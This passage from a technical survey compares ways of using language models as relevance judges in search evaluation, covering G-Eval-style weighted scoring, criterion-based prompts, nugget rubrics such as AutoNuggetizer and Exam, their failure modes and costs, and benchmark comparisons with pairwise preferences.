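In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) repeated the comparison using ChatGPT (a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5). They also tried prompts that asked for reasons. The table shows Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the model's and people's scores follow a straight line.

| Prompt, run with ChatGPT on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
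|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (as in G-Eval) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| No steps, score only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| No steps, score and then explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| No steps, analysis and then score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The written steps raised agreement on three of the criteria and lowered it on fluency. On a dialogue benchmark, they did not significantly change agreement on three of four criteria and lowered it on the fourth. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion, which would explain the weak effect.

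Asking for an explanation helped much more, even when the explanation came after the score and so couldn't have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its score picks one that is easy to explain, but they didn't test this. The wording of the prompt may matter more than the explanation. When they replaced the "scores ONLY" form with an ordinary question, ChatGPT still mostly answered with a bare number, but agreement rose on every criterion except relevance.

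They also couldn't reproduce the published G-Eval results, even with the code and GPT-4 answers the original team had released. The released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, while people had graded fluency from 1 to 5. Given these problems, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the original table don't mean much.

In another test with GPT-4, the steps made no difference. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, had GPT-4 draft detailed scoring criteria from examples that people had graded, then revise them where its scores disagreed with people's. With these criteria in the prompt, the average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.523 both with and without the automatic steps. The researchers think the steps mainly clarify the criteria, and so add nothing once the criteria are clear. In the main experiment, the detailed criteria raised the average from 0.493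 to 0.529.

For relevance judgments, this suggests working on the grade definitions first. Steps that only tell the judge to read the query, read the passage and choose a grade won't clarify the vague distinction between a 2 and a 3.

### Does the weighting help?

The evidence for weighting is stronger. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how well four judge models could pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weighted score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, weighting raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved from 72.2% to 79.3%.

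Much of the gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama's on 35%. In these ties, the weighted score favoured the right answer about 70% of the time for both models. The probabilities therefore contain information that the printed score leaves out, though that information is far from perfect.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six small open judges on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translation and helpfulness, and weighted scores beat the single most likely score in most usable runs. The best scoring scale was much less predictable. Each of the five they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of model and dataset.

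Written reasoning can reduce the benefit of weighting. After a model writes an argument for a score, it tends to put nearly all the probability on that score. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the typical spread of GPT-4o's separate scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length when it reasoned first. Weighting then raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.0 without reasoning. Judges using weighted scores did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

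This seems to contradict Chiang and Lee, who found that reasoning helped. The results may differ because the two teams collected scores differently. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one line of reasoning and read the probabilities at the end. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 answers, each with its own reasoning, and averaged the scores, so the average reflected any differences among the 20 lines of reasoning. The models and tasks were also different, and neither team used retrieved passages.

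### Weighted scores on retrieved passages

We have not yet found a test of the full G-Eval recipe on retrieved passages. Two teams have tested the weighting alone, but to rank passages for a searcher rather than to judge their relevance. They reordered the top 100 BM25 results by the model's scores.

*InstUPR* (Huang and Chen, 2024) took the weighting from G-Eval and asked FLAN-T5-XL, a small open model, to rate relevance from 1 to 5. The model gave most passages a 3, the same problem Liu and colleagues had described for summaries. Weighting raised nDCG@10 from 0.571 to 0.616 on the 2019 Deep Learning track and from 0.371 to 0.437 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks.

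Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, ran a similar test at Google with a version of PaLM 2 on eight BEIR datasets. With a scale from 0 to 4, ranking by the printed score gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.44, and ranking by the weighted score gave 0.50. But ranking by the likelihood of the top grade alone also gave 0.50, so any score fine enough to break ties could do about as well as an average over all the grades.

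Zhuang and colleagues warn that better ranking may not mean better judging. A ranker only has to put the passages for one query in the right order, but a judge's grades also have to mean the same thing from one query to the next. Weighting doesn't correct a judge that is half a grade too lenient. Still, weighted scores take little extra work to try when UMBRELA runs on an open model, whereas with a model that doesn't return probabilities, the sampling method needs 20 answers per passage.

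### Scoring relevance criterion by criterion

Another way to make a judge work in steps is to have it score several aspects of relevance first. At Bing, adding two aspect scores to the prompt had raised kappa by an average of 0.21. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, went further and gave each criterion its own prompt. The judge scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of four questions:

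- **Exactness:** how precisely does the passage answer the query?
- **Topicality:** is it about the subject of the whole query, and not just one word of it?
- **Coverage:** how much of the passage is about the query and related topics?
- **Contextual fit:** does it provide relevant background?

A fifth prompt gives the model the query, the passage, the four scores and the Deep Learning scale, and asks for a final grade. A simpler version adds up the four scores and converts the total to a grade, so 10 or more becomes a 3, 7 to 9 becomes a 2, 5 or 6 becomes a 1, and anything lower becomes a 0. Like G-Eval, the method guides the model's scoring, but the model doesn't write its own steps and the scores aren't weighted by probability.

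Passage D might get a 2 for exactness, 3 for topicality, 1 for coverage and 2 for contextual fit. The total of 8 becomes a grade of 2, and the low coverage score shows why the grade isn't higher. But the four scores don't come with reasons, so a reader can see which criterion scored low but not why.

Farzi and Dietz compared this method with their earlier UMBRELA results on the same models. The table shows Kendall's tau against the assessors' ranking of systems. The 2023 data are a sample of 25 queries.

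| Judge model | 2019: criteria | 2019: UMBRELA | 2020: criteria | 2020: UMBRELA | 2023: criteria | 2023: UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Separate criteria clearly helped FLAN-T5-large, the weakest model. For the two LLaMA models, the differences were about 0.02 or less, and UMBRELA was ahead in 2019. The extra prompts also made the criteria method about 5.4 times slower than UMBRELA with LLaMA-3-8B.

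Combining the criteria may not be what helps. With LLaMA-3-8B, topicality alone gave a tau of 0.955 on the 2023 sample, compared with 0.952 for all four criteria. On the 2020 data, contextual fit alone gave 0.911, compared with 0.871 for all four. The best single criterion changed with the model and the year, so nobody could have picked it in advance, and Farzi and Dietz recommend using all four as the safer choice.

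The labels were much less accurate than the rankings suggest. On the 2023 sample, LLaMA-3-8B matched the assessors' grade for 39% of the passages. It graded 60% of them 2 or 3, while the assessors gave those grades to 27%. Kappa for the usual binary split, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.27. When the model was wrong by two grades or more, it was too lenient 92% of the time. Splitting relevance into criteria doesn't eliminate leniency, at least in a model of this size.

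### GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, without being prompted to. Benescu and de Jong tested whether this changes relevance judgments by running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the passages from the 2019 Deep Learning track with its reasoning off and then on. The prompt defined the four grades, gave short examples and asked for a single number.

The assessors' average grade was 0.79. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, so reasoning moved the model further from the assessors. Most noticeably, the model gave a 1 to many passages that the assessors had graded 0. The number of passages that the assessors graded 0 and the model graded 3, the largest possible disagreement, also doubled to 94 with reasoning. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, also became more lenient when it reasoned.

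Benescu and de Jong argue that the assessors were often wrong. They read the 94 passages and concluded that 89 deserved a high grade. One passage, for the query "do goldfish grow", says that average ones are four to six inches long and can grow to seven, but the printed excerpt doesn't name the fish. The assessor gave it a 0, while GPT-5.1 gave it a 2 without reasoning and a 3 with reasoning. Another passage, for a query about the difference between two McDonald's burgers, says that one has a single slice of cheese instead of two. The assessor also gave it a 0.

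Some of this is probably right, since Parry and colleagues also found jumps from 0 to 3 when academics relabelled passages from this track. But a 0 can come from a strict rule that a passage must make sense by itself, rather than from a mistake.

The count of 89 is less reliable. Benescu and de Jong knew which grades the model had given, and no independent annotators checked their decisions. Some of the examples they print are doubtful. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", the passage describes adults that live 7 to 10 days and lay their eggs in moist soil. Fleas normally lay their eggs on an animal, so the passage may be about a different insect. For "example of monotonic function", the passage only mentions a share that grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next.

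Even if all 89 were labelling errors, they would account for only about 7% of the gap between the assessors' average grade and that of GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Most of the gap comes from smaller disagreements that Benescu and de Jong didn't check, such as whether a passage counts as related at all. They also didn't rank the track's systems with the two sets of GPT-5.1 labels, so we don't know whether the extra leniency would change which system ranks first.

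## Nugget rubrics: checking a passage against a list of facts or questions

A nugget is a small fact, or a question with a short answer, that a good response to a query should cover. A nugget rubric is the list of nuggets for one query. The judge checks a passage against each nugget, and a formula turns the results into a score. The individual results show which parts of the information need the passage met. But the score depends on the list as well as the judge, so a bad list can make the score misleading even if the judge checks every nugget correctly.

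### From definition questions to whole documents

Nuggets began at NIST, in a small trial of systems that answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". As Voorhees reports in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), assessors first gave each response overall marks out of 10 for content and organisation, but they interpreted organisation differently. They then tried a more mechanical method, in which each assessor listed facts about the subject that would be clearly present in a response or clearly absent, and marked as vital the ones that any good definition had to include.

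For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the list had three vital nuggets (his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment) and three optional ones, including his autobiography. One response covered two of the vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. Optional nuggets didn't count towards recall, but every nugget found, vital or optional, allowed the response another 100 characters before it lost marks for length. Without a length limit, as Voorhees points out, a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire collection. When a second assessor repeated the exercise, only two of the eight systems swapped places in the ranking, and their scores were almost equal. NIST later used the method for the definition questions in the TREC 2003 question answering track.

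Pavlu, Rajput and colleagues (2012), in *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections*, used nuggets to label documents. Google listed 233 million results for "Barack Obama" in 2011, but they argued that most of the relevant ones probably contained only information that was also in his biography. A list of relevant facts should therefore be much shorter than a list of relevant documents. Their assessors, mainly graduate students, copied the smallest useful pieces of text, the nuggets, out of relevant documents. A program then looked for the words of each nugget in other documents and gave a higher score when those words were close together. A document's overall score was its highest score for any one nugget.

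The program had no language model, so it matched text by shared words. It could match "goldfish can reach 20 centimetres" with a sentence that used most of those words, but not with "the fish end up as long as a dinner plate". Language models can match text by meaning, and they can also write the list.

### Questions written from the query alone

The EXAM method originally used multiple-choice questions that people had written for school textbooks. A passage got credit if an older question-answering program could pick the right answer after reading it. In *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) replaced both the questions and the program with language models. They call their version RUBRIC, but Arabzadeh and Clarke call it Exam.

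Given only the query, GPT-3.5 writes ten short questions, with instructions to make them insightful and avoid basic ones. A smaller model, FLAN-T5-large, then grades how well a passage answers each question, one at a time, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely and accurately). It also extracts the answer so that a person can check it. The passage's label is its highest grade across the ten questions.

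For the query "When did rock'n'roll begin?", GPT-3.5 generated ten questions, including who the pioneers were, what influenced them, and whether historians agree on an exact start. None of the ten simply asks when rock'n'roll began, perhaps because the prompt discourages basic questions. As a result, a passage saying that the era "began around 1950" got a 4, while a dictionary entry that places the music in the 1950s got a 5 because it names Elvis Presley and so answers the question about pioneers.

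Writing the list from the query alone requires no relevance judgments, and the list can't favour the wording of particular passages. But it can only include questions the model generates, so it may miss some that matter. Farzi and Dietz intend people to correct the questions, although they tested the method without corrections. They also intend the list to stay secret, since a system with access to it could tailor its results to the questions.

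A similar method can grade a whole set of search results at once. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (2026), used the small model gpt-4.1-nano to split a topic into sub-questions. The model then read the openings of up to 20 retrieved documents together and gave each sub-question a 2, 1 or 0. The final score is the total divided by the highest possible total. It measures how much of the topic the results cover together, but not which documents are relevant.

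### Facts drawn from relevant passages

AutoNuggetizer, the tool behind the nugget scores in the TREC 2024 RAG track, takes its nuggets from the collection. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how it works, with GPT-4o doing every step after the first:

1. **Choose passages.** The tool takes every passage with a relevance grade of at least 1. The grades come either from NIST's assessors or from UMBRELA.
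2. **Extract and merge.** The model gets the query, up to ten passages and the list so far, and returns an updated list. Each nugget is a statement of 1 to 12 words. The prompt forbids redundancy, limits the list to 30 nuggets and asks for the most important ones first. This repeats until the model has read all the passages.
3. **Mark importance.** The model marks each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
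4. **Shorten the list.** The tool keeps the top 20 nuggets. This mostly removes okay ones, but it can remove vital ones if there are more than 20.
5. **Match.** The model reads a text with up to ten nuggets at a time and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The last step resembles the support check described earlier for citations, but the statements come from a fixed list instead of a system's answer. In the RAG track, the texts were answers of up to 400 words. Arabzadeh and Clarke later applied the same steps to single passages.

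AutoNuggetizer builds its list from passages that have already been judged for relevance. If UMBRELA makes those judgments, its mistakes can affect the list. A fact will be missing if UMBRELA gives a 0 to the only passage that contains it. The cutoff also lets in passages that are merely on topic. Passage B, about the breeding of goldfish in China, correctly gets a 1 for "do goldfish grow", so AutoNuggetizer would read it. Only the model's judgment in step 2 would then keep facts about carp off the list.

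In the RAG track, the fully automatic method ranked systems overall much as the assessors did, but it agreed with them far less on individual queries.

### Turning the labels into a score

A supported nugget earns 1 point, a partly supported one 0.5 and an unsupported one 0. If $s_i$ is the number of points for nugget $i$, and the list has $n_v$ vital and $n_o$ okay nuggets, the three basic scores are:

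$$\text{All} = \frac{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i}{n_v + n_o}$$

$$\text{Vital} = \frac{\sum_{\text{vital}} s_i}{n_v}$$

$$\text{Weighted} = \frac{\sum_{\text{vital}} s_i + 0.5 \sum_{\text{okay}} s_i}{n_v + 0.5\, n_o}$$

Each also has a strict version, in which partial support earns nothing. In an invented example, a passage is checked against three vital nuggets and two okay ones. It fully supports one vital nugget and both okay ones, partly supports a second vital nugget and doesn't support the third.

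| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 0.70 |
| All strict | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 0.60 |
| Vital | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 | 0.50 |
| Vital strict | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Weighted | (1.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (3 + 0.5 × 2) | 0.625 |
| Weighted strict | (1 + 0.5 × 2) / (3 + 0.5 × 2) | 0.50 |

The same labels give scores from 0.33 to 0.70. Pradeep and colleagues use Vital strict as their main score, which makes sense for a long answer with room for every vital fact. But it can give a low score to a short passage that answers one part of the query perfectly and has no room for the rest.

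When each question gets a grade, the passage's score can be either the maximum grade or the mean. Arabzadeh and Clarke tested both, using grades from 1 to 5. Suppose a passage gets a 5 on one of ten questions and a 1 on the other nine. Its maximum is 5, and its mean is (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4. A second passage touches on everything and gets a 2 on every question, so its maximum and mean are both 2. The first passage therefore ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean.

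With the maximum, a passage counts as relevant if it answers any part of the need well. This is close to the usual TREC practice, in which one useful piece of information can be enough. The mean measures how much of the whole need a single passage covers. That is a reasonable measure for a finished answer, but a search engine can cover the need with several passages that each answer one question.

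Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because every extra question is another chance to accept a bad passage. If a judge wrongly gave a high grade on 5% of questions, and these errors were independent, an irrelevant passage would have a 40% chance of at least one high grade on a list of ten. Real errors aren't independent, but the risk remains. On the 2020 Deep Learning track, Farzi and Dietz found that 3,375 passages got a 4 or 5 on at least one question, and assessors had graded 2,377 of those 0 or 1. The small judge model probably accounts for some of this. Their software can also require a high grade on several questions, so that one wrong high grade wouldn't be enough to accept a passage.

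### A rubric for the goldfish query

Here is a short invented rubric for "do goldfish grow", with the labels that a careful judge might give to the four invented passages from earlier:

| Nugget | Importance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish keep growing for years | Vital | Full | None | Partial | Full |
| A goldfish can grow past 20 centimetres | Vital | Full | None | None | None |
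| Goldfish grow larger when they have more room | Okay | Partial | None | None | None |
| Dirty water slows their growth | Okay | None | None | None | None |
| **Vital score** | | **1.00** | **0.00** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| **All score** | | **0.63** | **0.00** | **0.13** | **0.25** |

The rubric separates passages C and D, which could tie under direct scoring, because only passage D states that the fish keep growing.

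Passage B drops from a 1 to a 0. A rubric has no equivalent of the "related" grade, so a passage about goldfish that contains none of the nuggets scores the same as a passage about car insurance. This matters when comparing nugget scores with assessors' grades, because nDCG gives some credit for a 1.

The list also fixes how the query is interpreted. Passage D loses half of its Vital score because the second nugget, how big the fish get, is labeled vital, on the assumption that the searcher wants to know this. If that nugget were labeled okay instead, passage D would get a Vital score of 1.00. An assessor makes the same kind of decision without stating it, but anyone can see the decision in a nugget list and object to it.

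### When one nugget is enough

*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) counts a document as relevant if and only if it supports at least one nugget, rather than averaging over the list. This is the maximum rule applied to yes-or-no labels, and it is similar to the best-match score that Pavlu and colleagues used.

They worked with 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. The questions are long, which makes it hard to judge a document against the whole question, so the team used nuggets. GPT-4o had extracted 640 nuggets from the questions and their posted answers, about three per question. Cohere's model Command A then identified which documents supported which nuggets. Because the nuggets came from existing answers, nobody had to judge any documents first, but few search queries come with an answer.

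Under this rule, a document that supports one minor nugget counts as much as a document that supports them all. To see whether the results cover the whole question, Kuissi and colleagues also measured how many nuggets the top 20 documents supported together. They then replaced the documents with versions from a year later and ranked 14 retrieval models again. The ranking by relevant documents found in the top 50 barely changed (Kendall's tau of 0.978), while the ranking by nugget coverage changed more (0.692). Both rankings used Command A's labels, so these figures measure how much the benchmark's rankings change over time, not how accurate the judge is.

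### Lists that people edit or write

In the TREC 2024 RAG track, NIST's assessors also edited or wrote nugget lists. For some queries, they got 30 draft nuggets from GPT-4o, without importance labels, and added, deleted and combined nuggets while consulting the relevant documents. For other queries, they wrote the whole list themselves. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos et al., 2025) reports that editing took about an hour per query and writing from scratch took about two and a half hours. The assessors' lists averaged about 14 nuggets, compared with about 18 in the automatic lists for the same queries.

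For one query, "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", an automatic list included the nugget "African rulers sold war captives, criminals, and debtors", labeled "vital". The assessor's edited list has a separate nugget for each of the three groups, each labeled only "okay". The split makes matching easier because an answer that mentions only war captives no longer needs a "partly supported" label.

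Pradeep and colleagues take the hour of work per query as a sign that the assessors weren't just approving the drafts. That's fair, but someone can spend an hour improving a draft and still not notice what it leaves out. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) objects to model drafts for this reason, since people who see a model's suggestion before they form their own opinion tend to accept it.

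Dietz's prototype reverses the order. An expert reads responses from anonymous systems in random order and highlights the important parts or takes notes. A model then turns those highlights or notes into a nugget. In one example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry, and the model writes a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime there. Before saving the nugget, the expert can edit its wording and see which responses it would match. This can show whether the nugget is too specific to match any response or so general that it matches every good one.

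The expert also sorts the nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". AutoNuggetizer has no equivalent of "avoid", so false statements don't lower a text's score. Dietz doesn't test whether the new procedure produces better lists than editing drafts does, so the argument for it relies on earlier research into how people respond to AI suggestions.

### How rubrics fail

**Missing nuggets.** A relevant passage scores badly if no nugget on the list covers what it says. For the query "what is the best way to get clothes white", one of the RUBRIC questions asked how soaking clothes in bleach affects their whiteness. Farzi and Dietz found relevant passages about bleach that didn't technically answer it, and they suggest asking "Will bleach turn clothes white?" instead. Limiting the number of nuggets can also remove useful ones. *RAVine* (2025), which presents an evaluation method for AI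 search agents, raised its limit from 30 to 60 after checking how many vital nuggets each query produced. It also reports two cases in which the model extracted nothing from relevant passages, even after several attempts.

**Overlapping nuggets.** Three of the 11 vital nuggets in the automatic list about African rulers overlap, although the prompt told GPT-4o to avoid redundancy. One is that the rulers' involvement was "crucial" for the slave trade, another is that their cooperation made it large-scale, and the third is that their complicity was "essential" for its scale. An answer that makes this one point could get credit for all three. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a more thorough method for removing overlap, which groups paraphrased questions and keeps one from each group.

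Some nugget questions are so easy to answer that a positive grade is weak evidence of relevance and can be misleading. In the rock'n'roll example, 116 passages that the assessors had rejected still got a positive grade for the question of whether the music evolved from existing styles. The lists by Tran and colleagues have a similar problem. For a topic about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on AI, the first sub-question is who Hinton is, which almost any document about him answers.

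GPT-4o can misjudge how important a nugget is. It marked 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, while assessors marked 59% to 61% of theirs vital for the same queries. The lists were different, so this is only a rough comparison. A clearer example is the nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts", which is on two automatic lists for the same query. GPT-4o marked it vital on the list built from UMBRELA's relevance labels but okay on the list built from the assessors' labels. The assessor who edited the nuggets marked it vital. An answer without this fact would lose Vital points on one automatic list and none on the other.

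**Errors in matching.** The judge can report an answer that isn't in the passage. Farzi and Dietz checked 200 grades by hand for the rock'n'roll query, covering ten questions for each of 20 passages. For 16 of the passages, FLAN-T5-large extracted the answer "worldwide" to a question about the music's impact, although the passages didn't discuss that impact. Farzi and Dietz suspect the model answered from memory. Among the high grades, about 75 of the extracted answers were right and 41 were wrong, although many of the passages with wrong answers still deserved their grades.

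People and models also apply the "partly supported" label differently. When GPT-4o and the assessors matched the same edited nuggets to the same answers, GPT-4o chose "partly supported" 18.7% of the time and the assessors 6.6%. GPT-4o chose full support less often than the assessors, 27.2% compared with 35.6%, so its strict scores were lower. Only one assessor labelled each query, and Pradeep and colleagues caution that two assessors might also have differed.

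A sample answer about African rulers shows how these differences combine to change the score. It says that the rulers took captives to the coast but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o counted the nugget about coastal forts as supported, but the assessor didn't. Over the complete lists, GPT-4o counted four of nine vital nuggets as supported, for a Vital strict score of 0.44, while the assessor counted one of six, for a score of 0.17.

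**Queries without a fixed list of facts.** Some queries have many good answers that share few facts. One query in the RAG track asks why Dame Van Winkle, a character in a short story, "was portrayed so negatively". Two good essays could give entirely different reasons, so one would fail if judged against a list drawn from the other. Arabzadeh and Clarke found that nugget methods performed poorly on ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers, and suggest that the wide range of possible nuggets is the cause. *DoGMaTiQ* partly addresses this by allowing a nugget question to have several accepted answers, with a model deciding whether a response must give all of them or just one. This helps only if someone can list the acceptable answers in advance.

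### What each format costs

Suppose that a team wants to judge 200 passages for each of 50 queries, which makes 10,000 query-passage pairs.

| Method | Model calls or samples |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 10,000 calls |
| G-Eval-style scoring, 20 samples per pair | 200,000 samples |
| Ten questions, one per call | 100,000 calls, plus 50 to write the lists |
| All nuggets in one call | 10,000 calls, plus those to make the lists |

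G-Eval-style scoring also needs only 10,000 calls if the model returns its probabilities. AutoNuggetizer needs more calls than the last row suggests, because it matches at most ten nuggets per call. A full list of 20 takes two calls per passage, or 20,000 calls. If UMBRELA has to grade the passages first, it adds 10,000. Making the lists takes far fewer calls. If 80 of the 200 passages for each query score at least 1, extraction takes eight calls per query and marking importance takes up to three more, or about 550 for all 50 queries. The total is roughly 30,550 calls, about three times as many as for direct scoring.

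The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price. Farzi and Dietz used FLAN-T5-large to grade all 9,260 passages from the 2019 Deep Learning track on ten questions each, within an hour on one graphics processor. A large commercial model could cost much more for a tenth of those 92,000-plus grades. Putting all the nuggets in one call avoids resending the passage for each one, but it makes the output more fragile. AutoNuggetizer matches labels to nuggets by their order in a plain list, so if the model skipped one, every later label could end up with the wrong nugget.

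A single call can also lose the main benefit of a rubric, which is that people can check the judgment on each item. Tran and colleagues tried a five-item checklist for which the judge returns only the total. A total of 3 doesn't show which three items the text satisfied.

If people make the lists, their time is likely to be the largest expense. At the rates NIST recorded, 50 lists would take about 50 hours to edit or 125 hours to write from scratch. That time doesn't grow with the number of passages, so human-made lists are more worthwhile for a collection that many teams will use than for a single test.

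## Benchmarks that run several formats on the same passages

Most of the results so far come from different models, years and collections, so they can't show which format works best. Arabzadeh and Clarke tested five formats with the same model, GPT-4o at a temperature of 0, on the same passages. They used the labelled passages of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning tracks and 200 questions from ANTIQUE, the Yahoo Answers collection, with answers that people had graded on four levels.

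The five formats tested are a yes/no prompt, UMBRELA, Exam's ten questions, AutoNuggetizer and pairwise preference. G-Eval-style scoring was not tested.

### Pairwise preference judging

A preference judge gets a query and two passages and picks the more relevant one. It doesn't need a grade scale, so it can separate goldfish passages C and D even if both deserve a 2.

Arabzadeh and Clarke found no established tool for pairwise preference judgments, so they adapted the instructions from an earlier study with human preference judges. The order of the passages can affect a model's choice, so they asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted.

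*Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) describes a common objection to preference judging, which is that preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If earlier answers can't be used to infer later ones, every pair needs its own judgment, so 200 passages need 19,900 judgments. Arabzadeh and Clarke sampled fewer than seven pairs per passage and scored each passage by how many pairings it won. Even with this sampling, the 10,000 passages in the earlier cost example could take nearly 140,000 calls, compared with 10,000 for direct scoring.

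### First test: ordering pairs of passages

The first test measures whether a method puts two passages in the same order as the assessors did. Arabzadeh and Clarke sorted the passages for each query into three groups. "Best" passages had the query's highest grade, "unacceptable" ones had a grade of 0, and "acceptable" ones were in between. They then compared pairs of passages from different groups. A method could agree with the assessors' order, reverse it, or give both passages the same score. Only the order counts, so a judge that is equally lenient with every passage is not penalized unless its leniency creates ties.

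Preferences did best, agreeing with the assessors on an average of 91% of the best-versus-unacceptable pairs across the four collections, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for AutoNuggetizer's All score. On the harder best-versus-acceptable pairs, preferences agreed with the assessors 71% of the time. The yes/no prompt's 77% tie rate, mentioned earlier, comes from these pairs.

Many of those ties aren't mistakes, since a perfect yes/no judge would accept both a passage that deserves a 3 and one that deserves a 2. Results on this test therefore depend on how fine-grained the scores are as well as how good the judgment is, and part of UMBRELA's gap comes from having only four labels. Weighting UMBRELA's grades by their probabilities would break most of its ties, so the missing G-Eval-style entry might have come closer to preferences.

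On ANTIQUE, most methods produced more ties, and the nugget methods that had done acceptably on the TREC passages struggled.

Arabzadeh and Clarke inferred the human preferences in this experiment from grades, so no person compared two passages side by side. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, compared a pairwise model judge with direct human annotations. The judge and the annotators agreed 78% of the time on a sample of 200, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement rose to 86% when the two items were far apart in the benchmark's ranking.

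### Second test: ranking systems through compatibility

The second test compares rankings of search systems. The usual measure, nDCG, needs a gain for each passage, and it isn't obvious what gain to give a passage that won five pairings or covered 40% of the nuggets. Arabzadeh and Clarke therefore used compatibility, which only needs the passages to be ordered.

First, sort the passages for a query by the judge's scores and leave out the non-relevant ones. This gives an ideal ranking, or several if some passages tie, because tied passages can go in any order. Then measure how similar the system's ranking $R$ is to each ideal ranking $I$, and keep the highest result:

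$$\text{compatibility}(R) = \max_{I}\ \text{RBO}(R, I)$$

RBO stands for rank-biased overlap. At each depth $d$, it takes the share of passages that the top $d$ of both rankings have in common, and it gives less weight to greater depths:

$$\text{RBO}(R, I) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_{1:d} \cap I_{1:d}|}{d}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the value used here, each depth counts 10% less than the one before.

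Suppose a system returns passages A, C and D in that order, and the judge gives them a 3, a 2 and a 2. Both A, C, D and A, D, C are ideal, so the system matches one of them exactly. If the judge instead scores D above C, only A, D, C is ideal. The overlap between the system's order and the ideal one is then 1 at the first rank, 1/2 at the second and 1 at the third. If we stop there and scale the result so that a perfect match gives 1, the system gets 0.83.

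Arabzadeh and Clarke ranked the TREC runs by compatibility with each method's labels, then used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with the official ones, which use nDCG@10 and the assessors' grades. ANTIQUE had too few runs for this test.

| Labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' own grades | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Yes/no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
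| Exam, maximum grade | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Exam, mean grade | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.832 |
| AutoNuggetizer, All | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| AutoNuggetizer, Vital strict | 0.836 | 0.685 | 0.712 |
| Preferences | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

The first row shows that even with the assessors' own grades, compatibility doesn't reproduce the nDCG ranking exactly. The practical limit for tau in 2021 was therefore 0.916, and a method that reached 0.904 was close to it. UMBRELA's figures here differ from those in its original validation for the same reason, since that validation used nDCG for both the human and the model grades.

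UMBRELA came first or second every year, and the yes/no prompt, the coarsest format, came first in two of the three years. Preferences came second in 2019, behind UMBRELA by about three of the 630 pairs of runs, but fell well behind in the other two years. The nugget scores depended heavily on the formula. In 2020, the same matches between nuggets and passages gave a tau of 0.866 with the All score and 0.685 with Vital strict.

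### Why preferences win only the first test

Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that preference judges succeed on the first test because it is almost exactly the task they perform, choosing the better of two passages. They suggest that UMBRELA does well on the second test because it imitates the way assessors assign grades, and they point out that the official ranking is built from grades.

The treatment of ties probably matters too. If two systems return the same passages and differ only in how they order those graded 3, they get the same nDCG. Preference scores are likely to separate the two systems, which can make the resulting ranking differ from the official one. The preference judge may be right about which passage is better, but it gets no credit for this in the test. Yes/no labels leave many more ties, and compatibility breaks each tie in the system's favour.

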